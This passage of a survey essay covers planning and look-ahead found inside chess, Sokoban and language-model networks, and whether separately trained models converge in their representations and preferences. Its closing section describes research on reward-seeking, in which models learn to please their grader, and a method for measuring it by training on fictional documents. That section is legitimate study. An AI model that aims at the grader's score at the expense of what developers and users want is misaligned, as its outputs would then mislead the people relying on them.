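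The twelfth head in layer 12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles but mattered less in the others. In 123 puzzles, patching any single head had little effect. The twelfth head also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active when the line did not. Someone looking for "the look-ahead head" in a second network could therefore miss it by testing the wrong kind of position.

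Cruz also examined how much further ahead the network looks. In many types of puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent recaptures on the square of the third move, and barely visible in 11233 puzzles. The same patterns of squares seemed to matter whether they occurred at moves one to three or three to five, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate one for each distance. A probe predicted the seventh move slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, counting four moves by the player and three by the opponent, but the evidence for the seventh is weak.

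Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one. To test for comparison, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, one starting line A and the other line B, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the square of B's third move often made the network more likely to play A's first move. The network's choice of first move therefore depends partly on what each line leads to.

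The evidence for look-ahead is weaker for the opponent's moves. A probe can predict them, but in both studies, patching the squares they land on had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves landed there too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse.

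Cruz says he cannot tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A network trained on thousands of knight sacrifices followed by a rook's checkmate might recognize the whole combination at once, and it would need information from h4 just as a planning network would. The experiments make it very unlikely that the network follows a purely local rule such as "check with the knight when you can," but they don't show that it follows a step-by-step procedure that would work equally well in kinds of positions that never occurred in training.

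### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of positions where this mechanism finds the winning move but the network does not play it. The figures here come from the study's 2026 revision.

Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the *logit lens*, a method for finding out what a network would answer if it stopped early. They disabled every layer after a chosen one and used the network's usual last step to turn the activations into move probabilities. They call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network has the right answer at an intermediate layer but a wrong one at the end. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network found all of the player's later moves once the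 earlier ones had been played for it.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the right move had come first in a middle layer by luck. The square of the third move again had an outsized effect in the middle and later layers. Zeroing the single weight in the twelfth head again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. The causal effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the right move started with a lower probability, which had less room to fall. On the whole, the look-ahead mechanism still worked, but its result did not determine the network's move.

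In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. To measure whether its layers differed in their taste for risk, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote rules for judging features such as the safety of the king. For a feature *c*, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

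preference for *c* = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*m*) × (*c* after move *m* − *c* before it)

If a layer gives a probability of 70% to a move that improves the king's safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 7 − 6 = +1. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

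Sandmann and colleagues then computed a steering vector that reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats and added it at layer 13, just before the last layer. With the vector, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the vector's strength on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles. On that set, the network with the vector solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved without the vector. Random vectors did much worse.

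This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, though it may not be the whole cause. In the ordinary set, the same vector solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The vector may partly work by making the network favor riskier moves, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. Its larger effect on forgotten puzzles fits the idea that the network had already found their solutions and the vector allowed them to reach the output.

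In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, so the final block of that layer, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it. These puzzles are exceptions, because the last layer's changes are usually right and make the network a much better player overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had an Elo rating (a measure based on players' results against one another) of 2268, compared with 1670 for the version that stopped one layer earlier.

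The network also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from the same shared layers. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the position after the right move and the position after the network's actual choice. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move. This resembles the disagreement between actor and critic in the CoinRun agent, but the value head's task was easier here because the sacrifice had already happened in the positions it evaluated.

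On each forgotten puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have favored that move over the safe one. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a pattern that works in the games it trained on.

Finding an algorithm in a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. An observer also needs to know what else influences the output and how strongly. Someone who had found the look-ahead in Leela and tested it only on solved puzzles would have predicted thousands of sacrifices that the network never plays. Two networks could share the same look-ahead and still play differently because one has a stronger bias towards safety in its last layer. Whether a solution that the network computes but overrides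 is part of what it is trying to do depends on what counts as a goal.

### Plans laid out on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid with walls, pushing four boxes onto four targets. Moving into a box pushes it one square. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that uses the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) design, introduced by Guez and colleagues in 2019. "Model-free" means that the agent was built without a separate component for predicting the results of its actions or a search program to use those predictions. The agent has three convolutional layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each pass is called a "tick". Each layer stores 32 channels of values for each square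 of the board and carries them over to the next tick and the next move. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Like other DRC agents, it solved more of the harder levels if the experimenters made it stand still for a few steps first, as though it used the time to plan.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would take the form of a map rather than a list. They gave every square two labels:

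- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

These labels describe the future, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after the agent had finished the level. They then trained linear probes to predict each square's labels from the 32 activations at that square. For box pushes, the second-layer probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real cases found; 1 is perfect.) Probes that used the raw contents of the square and its eight neighbours instead of the activations scored only 0.40 to 0.42.

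They also tested whether the agent stored its plan as a list of moves. Probes for "the action in one step", "the action in two steps" and so on did only a little better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. An experimenter who had looked only for such a list might have concluded that the agent had no plan, much as researchers who probed for black discs had missed the simple code in the Othello network.

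Together, the probes' predictions across the board form chains of arrows that link boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these chains develop from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box, some grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what it later did.

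Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows guide the agent by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations on squares along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In levels where the routes were for a box, it pushed the box the long way and solved the level in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of similar size produced the long route in about 30% of cases for the agent and 4% to 32% for boxes. The activations therefore meet the definition of a plan representation, because they encode future actions and help to cause them.

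### Channels that hold the path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a second agent with the same three-layer, three-tick design. They had trained it for an earlier study, for longer than Bush and colleagues trained theirs, and on coloured pixels rather than symbols for walls and boxes. They found that they could read the plan without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. (In some channels, the sign is reversed or the whole pattern sits a square or so to one side.)

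They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as *path channels*, which hold the future movements of boxes, of the agent, or a mixture of directions. To test this, they erased a group of channels' state from the previous step while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture. Erasing the state of the 59 path channels lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

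Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later moves, so the agent can plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box will go right from a square now and another will go down from it later, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is done, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

Editing these channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than adding probe vectors did. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. Edits to the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

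Because single channels hold the plan, the weights between them show how the agent builds it. A convolutional network computes each new activation from the activations on nearby squares, using a small grid of weights called a *kernel*. In this agent, one set of kernels starts short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. Others extend them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Kernels that continue straight have larger weights than those that turn, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

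### A blocked path

The same kernels also remove paths that lead nowhere. In an invented example with simpler numbers, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor that runs to the right through squares 2 and 3 and ends in a wall on square 4. The target is beyond the wall, and the only route to it starts by going down from square 1. At first, the box-right channel has an activation of 1 on squares 1, 2 and 3, while the box-down channel has 0.5 on square 1. The wall keeps the box-right channel at −2 on square 4.

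At every tick, each corridor square takes its own box-right activation and adds that of the square to its right. The sum is limited to the range from −1 to 1. The box-down activation stays the same.

| Tick | Right from 1 | Right from 2 | Right from 3 | Wall on 4 | Down from 1 | Stronger on square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Right |
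| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Right |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Down |

The negative value moves back along the corridor until it reaches the box, and at tick 4 the plan switches to the real route. If an experimenter changed the −2 to +2, the corridor squares would stay at 1 and the plan would run into the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues changed the real agent's activations in a very similar way. In a large level they designed, a path growing backwards from the target ran past the correct turning and ended at a wall. A negative activation spread back from the wall, the path weakened, and the agent found the right route from the turning. When they made the activations at the wall positive, the agent's plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative activation.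 Making that activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They expected the second figure to be lower because negative values in short-term channels also help select a direction.

The agent's preference for short routes also comes from this process. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so it should prefer shorter routes, and it usually does. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels encode a route's length. Instead, paths grow one square at a time, so a short path normally connects first. They tested this by starting the agent with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each needing two more squares. The agent chose the longer one. When the long path needed three more squares and the short path needed two, it chose the shorter one. A probe for route length in these channels would have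 found nothing, even though the agent behaves as if length mattered.

Boxes also end up on targets partly because of where the paths begin. Kernels that respond to a target start the chains that grow backwards from it. If other kernels started those chains at a different object, the same path channels and extension kernels might plan routes to that object instead. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't test this, but the mechanism suggests that two agents could share nearly all of their planning machinery and still pursue different goals.

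### How many networks, and how much convergence?

All the interventions described in this section come from three networks:

| Study | Network used for interventions | Other networks examined |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | One Leela transformer | None |
| Cruz | The same one | None |
| Sandmann and colleagues | The same one | Several other Leela networks, for forgotten puzzles only |
| Bush and colleagues | One DRC agent | DRC agents of two other shapes, a ResNet agent, and a DRC agent for another game |
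| Taufeeque and colleagues | A second DRC agent | Four more DRC agents from different random seeds |

The chess evidence therefore shows that look-ahead can develop in a network, but not that separately trained networks develop the same kind. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, although the networks varied in width, depth and training. The networks' answers change from layer to layer in a similar way, but the other networks may not look ahead by the same means, and a preference for safety may not be what displaces their solutions. Nobody in these studies searched a second chess network for a head that carries information from the third move to the first.

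Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method to look for path channels in four additional Sokoban agents. Across these and the original agent, it found between 28 and 38 channels per agent, including both short-term and long-term ones. The counts are approximate because the method matched the hand-made labels for box and agent channels only moderately well in the original agent (an F1 score of 0.74). All five agents had kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards, and most of them clearly showed the pattern of weights that lets one direction suppress the others. This is evidence that separately trained networks converge on an algorithm, which is the weaker of the two claims that Barez and colleagues distinguish. It is more direct evidence than a similarity score because it compares weights whose function is known.

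Bush and colleagues studied a sixth case, an agent with a different form of input, and their probes found the same content, the direction of the next push from each square. They also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent with one layer and nine ticks, in another with nine layers and one tick, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Their most useful comparison may be the ResNet agent, which also plays Sokoban but has a different convolutional design, without the DRC's repeated ticks. If its plans take the same form, the DRC design alone cannot explain the similarity.

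Even so, all of these designs make it easy to store a plan as a map of moves on the board. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square and keeps its activations in the shape of the board. Leela gives each square its own activations and derives each move from those of two squares. A network without such a layout might store a plan quite differently. The chess and Sokoban networks also differ from each other, as Leela seems to store a future move mainly on the square where the piece will land, while the Sokoban agents mark a push on the square that the box will leave.

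Nobody has yet copied a plan from one of these networks into another. The five agents that Taufeeque and colleagues compared would be good candidates, because they share a design and have channels with matching labels. An experimenter could give two of them a level with two equally good routes, copy the path channels of the agent that goes left into the agent that goes right, and see whether the second agent changes its route. If it did, the two agents' plans would share a causal role as well as content. The test would be harder with language models, because their plans concern future words and can't be mapped onto a board.

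## Plans for future words across language-model families

All the interventions on look-ahead in chess were done on a single network. Language models allow a broader comparison because several teams have tested many of them on the same task, completing a rhyming couplet. The model receives a first line, such as "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and writes a second line that rhymes with it. It produces one token at a time, so it could write any sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the end. It could also choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

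In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The model usually wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. These features therefore count as a plan representation.

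This evidence comes from a small number of poems, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also did not analyse the activations on the last word of the first line, which matter in other models.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot couplet with a larger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, with the line ending in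 "mouse" or "house" about equally often. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The two Claude models seem to plan in the same place, but they come from one developer and nobody compared their activations directly.

### When a future word counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to decode a future word is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in this way requires no plan. They set two conditions for a representation of a future word or concept:

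- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model might continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a", that representation meets both conditions. By contrast, a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". This could be forward planning, but probably not backward planning, because "is" would be the next word whatever the capital was.

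Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smaller models could often produce the right answer but didn't choose the article to match it. In a similar task with numbers, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

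To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that express part of a model's computation as a small number of active features. In the accountant example, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promote "an". Switching off these planning features made "an" less likely in cases where the model had chosen the right article. Making them five times stronger made "an" more likely where the model had chosen wrongly, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

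To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, so the plan works largely through the features it activates.

The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the sound there, such as "rhymes with -ayed", then activated similar features in the second line, which led to the rhyming word.

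Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme often changed too. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the steered model supply it again. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the altered words had not made it more likely, and there was no strong backward planning.

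They did find traces of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such a feature while the model continued a children's story, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the feature's word. However, at most 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the word and prepared for it.

### Fourteen models at the line break

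*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between families. It covers 14 models: six from Qwen3, four from Google's Gemma-3 and four from Meta's Llama-3. The largest had 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui first tested whether each model's activations contained information about the rhyme it would write, and then whether the model used that information.

In the first test, each model completed 1,200 couplets, and linear probes were trained to predict the rhyming word from the activations at different tokens. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in the largest model of each family, probes at the line break in couplets did much better.

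Ma and Rui also compared the line break with the first token of the second line. The line break had an advantage in accuracy that grew with model size. If information about the rhyme simply built up as the model wrote, accuracy should have been at least as high at the later position. In Gemma-3, the largest difference at any layer rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the difference was clearly above zero only in larger models. This evidence suggests that the three families share more content at the line break as model size increases.

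The second test used activation patching. Ma and Rui wrote pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran a model on the "fright" version, replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" version, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One successful completion was "and hoped that someone would appear".

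When they replaced the activations in all layers at once, the results for four of the models were:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten other models, patching the line break never produced the new rhyme more than 7% of the time. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break, although probes could also read it there in the large Qwen and Llama models.

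Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed where the change happens. In the early layers, patching redirected the rhyme at the last word but not at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose. At layer 33, patching the line break redirected 63% of rhymes, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%.

Ma and Rui traced this handoff to attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations patched and saved each head's output at the line break. They then reran the prompt without the patch, inserting the saved outputs of selected heads. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time, while random sets of heads had no effect. The five heads achieved about 90% of the effect of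 patching everything at the line break in the best layer.

These patching results all come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair and condition. The interval is wide because the pairs differed so much, with rates at layer 33 ranging from 40% to 90%. The exact share that the five heads account for is therefore uncertain, and other rhyme sounds might involve different heads.

The difference between the models is better supported. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds, each based on 100 prompts. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

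Their patching test measures only which rhyme the model produces. In the five pairs they list, both prompts supply the same first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the rhyme could not influence those words. The result is evidence of forward planning at the line break, but it doesn't show whether the model composes the line to suit the rhyme.

### Steering in 23 models

Maar and colleagues had tested this more directly a few months earlier, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama families. They computed steering vectors from first lines with different end rhymes and added each vector at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

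This supports the difference that Ma and Rui found, but size alone doesn't explain it. Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, uses the line break, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Instruction tuning doesn't explain the difference either, because both the original and the instruction-tuned versions of the two Gemma models use the line break.

Differences in tokenization are another possible cause. In the prompts that Ma and Rui used, Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma treats them as two. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also have a separate token for the line break and don't use it for rhymes. Also, the example first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no final comma, yet steering at the line break still did little in Qwen and Llama.

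To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. For example, they removed "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so it should return to the original sound more often than chance only if the remaining words make that sound more likely. All 23 models did so. After steering, the models completed the line with the new sound about as often as they had completed unsteered lines with the original sound.

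Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", whereas Hanna and Ameisen found weak backward planning in Qwen-3. The two teams measured different things. A line can pass the deletion test even if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, as "in the" does for "night". In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry most of the steering effect influence word choice mainly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen steered only the sound features that their search rules identified, and they say those rules miss some, so they may have changed only part of the plan. Both sets of results are consistent with models preparing for a rhyme over a few words but rarely over a whole line.

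### Shared content without a shared causal role

At the line break, the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all carry information about the coming rhyme, which separate probes can decode from each of them. This information does not play the same causal role in all three, since changing it redirects the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but hardly ever in the others. Similarly, Usama and Chang's models were more alike in the layers before a decision than in those after it. Nobody has tested whether the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models represent the rhyme with the same geometry.

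A probe can succeed where a patch fails because attention heads copy information to places where the model may never use it. Ma and Rui point out that the line break may collect the sound of "fright" only because it attends to the previous word. Later words can still get the sound directly from "fright".

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a small probe on the prompt's last token predicted which of four common animals the model would choose, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly all layers. But when they replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the other animal appeared in less than 10% of cases in each model they patched. Comparing only the probes would therefore have greatly overestimated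 how much these models had planned.

### The same plan in another place?

A defender of convergence could reply that all the models have the same plan and only store it in different places. Qwen and Llama would keep it at the last word of the first line, while Gemma-3-27B copies it to the line break. This difference may matter little, since a model could follow the same plan from either place.

An experiment on Gemma-3-27B gives some support for this. Maar and colleagues prevented later words from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme when only one was blocked, but not when both were. The two tokens can therefore provide much the same information within a single model.

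But successful patching at the last word is weak evidence of a plan. That token contains the word to be rhymed, so patching "fear" over "fright" in the earliest layers is almost the same as changing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then change its rhyme, even if it doesn't select one until the end of the line it is writing. The sound "-ight" is a property of a word the model has read, and it becomes part of a plan only if the model uses it in advance to shape what it writes.

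A better test would keep the sound the same and change only the planned word. Suppose two first lines both end in "grab it", but one leads a model to "rabbit" and the other to "habit". An experimenter could patch the activations at "grab it" from the "habit" line into the "rabbit" line. If those activations contain only the sound, the ending should stay the same. If it switches to "habit", they contain something more specific than the sound. The two lines would have to be about similar things, because otherwise the patch might change the ending by changing the topic.

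Maar and colleagues also steered between "night" and "light" at the line break. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between sounds did. Even the models that use the line break may therefore store mostly a sound there, whereas the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku stood for particular words.

Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, seems to choose its rhyming word only at the end of the line. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the carrot couplet, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no representation of a future word that influenced the words leading up to it. Features for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only at the last step. However, their criteria require a representation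 of a particular future word, so they could have missed a plan that specifies only a sound. Gemma-2-2B did meet the criteria in some programming tasks, so it can plan in one task and improvise in another.

An experimenter could also test when a model uses the end of the first line to choose a rhyme, by hiding that ending while the model writes most of the second line and making it visible again for the last word. If the model normally looks up the rhyme only at the end, it should rhyme as often as before. If it plans ahead, the words before the rhyme should prepare for it less well. Running this test on Qwen, Llama and Gemma would show whether they use the information at the same stage, even if they store it in different places.

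To test whether two models encode the same plan, researchers would have to transfer it from one to the other. They could use some rhyme sounds to fit a simple map from Qwen's activations at the last word to Gemma's at the line break, then test the map on sounds they had left out. If the transferred activations made Gemma write the rhyme that Qwen would have written, the two models would share geometry as well as content. The transfer would also have to change the words before the rhyme, since otherwise it might carry only the sound. A failure would be harder to interpret because the map might be too simple or the chosen layer wrong.

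For now, the evidence supports a shared representation of the rhyme's sound better than a shared plan for the line. All the model families can use the sound at the end of the first line to choose a later rhyme, and they prepare for it to some extent. The clearest evidence that a model chooses a particular word before the line begins still comes from the two Claude models.

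## Whether shared training produces shared goals

Researchers have compared few networks' goals directly, so the case that goals converge rests partly on an argument about training. It has three premises:

1. Separately trained networks learn about the same world.
2. Few representations fit that world well, so networks that fit it end up with similar ones.
3. The same pressure acts on goals.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a version of the first two premises, and the evidence supports it fairly well when it comes to which inputs belong together. The premise about goals needs separate support. If a network mistakes wolves for dogs, further examples can expose the error, whatever the network is for, but no comparable examples can show that a goal is wrong. The approaching and avoiding agents, for instance, have different goals even though they live on the same grid and agree on every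 fact about it.

The training signal is what can shape a network's goals, so the premise has to mean that few goals would do well when networks learn from similar text or similar rewards. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a model of training that makes this plausible. In that model, any computation that influences an AI's actions can gain or lose influence through selection, so a motive gains influence the same way a skill does, by leading to reward.

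### Stated preferences in 23 language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

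They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome *o* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*o*) and variance σ²(*o*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = F( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where F(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *z*. Suppose the parrot has a mean utility of 1.2, another outcome has 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the parrot with probability F(1), or 84%. If both variances were 2, the probability would be F(0.5), or 69%.

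The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models contradicted themselves less. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between different models' lists of utilities for the 500 outcomes. The higher two models scored on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the more similar their utilities tended to be. The trend held across model families. They suspect that overlapping training text is the cause, and suggest that "evaluative" representations may converge as descriptive ones do.

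Part of the trend could come from noise. If every model had the same underlying preferences but weaker models answered less consistently, similarity would still rise with ability. For example, if noise made up half of the variation in each weak model's utilities and a tenth in each strong model's, two weak models would correlate at 0.5 and two strong ones at 0.9. Fitting each model twice, on separate halves of its answers, would show how much of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each one. Noise can't explain why strong models agree, so the high similarity among the strongest models is better evidence of shared preferences than the upward slope.

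Other researchers doubt that this kind of questioning measures anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that language models' cultural preferences changed a great deal with the format of the question, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. Mazeika and colleagues guard against one such format effect by swapping the order of the options, but a model that always answers "A" then ends up with a 50% preference for everything, which looks the same as indifference. The forced choice also leaves a model no way to answer that two outcomes are equally good.

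To test whether the models act on these utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility. The largest models gave that option more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance for a choice among several paintings, but the test still compares two kinds of verbal answer rather than answers with actions.

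They also used linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the models' activations. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. If such probes work on several models, those models share content. But a model trained on human writing needs to represent which outcomes people welcome, since that helps it predict what they write. How good people would think an outcome is, like the location of the marked square, is a fact about the world, and a model could represent it without having any goals. So agreement between utility probes might be further evidence for only the first two premises.

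The final experiment in *Utility Engineering* suggests that a model's knowledge of the world does not determine its utilities. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens from US census data and retrained a model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change extended to outcomes that were not in the retraining data. A little extra training thus changed the model's utilities while presumably leaving its knowledge much the same. If current models agree in their preferences, one reason may be that their developers train them toward similar ideas of a good assistant.

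### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning gives networks another thing in common, because every task comes with a way of scoring the result. A network could learn to aim at the score itself, and then networks trained on quite different tasks might end up with what sounds like the same goal.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour seldom reveals this, because a good grader rewards what the developer wants. They therefore changed the model's beliefs:

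1. They generated thousands of documents about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

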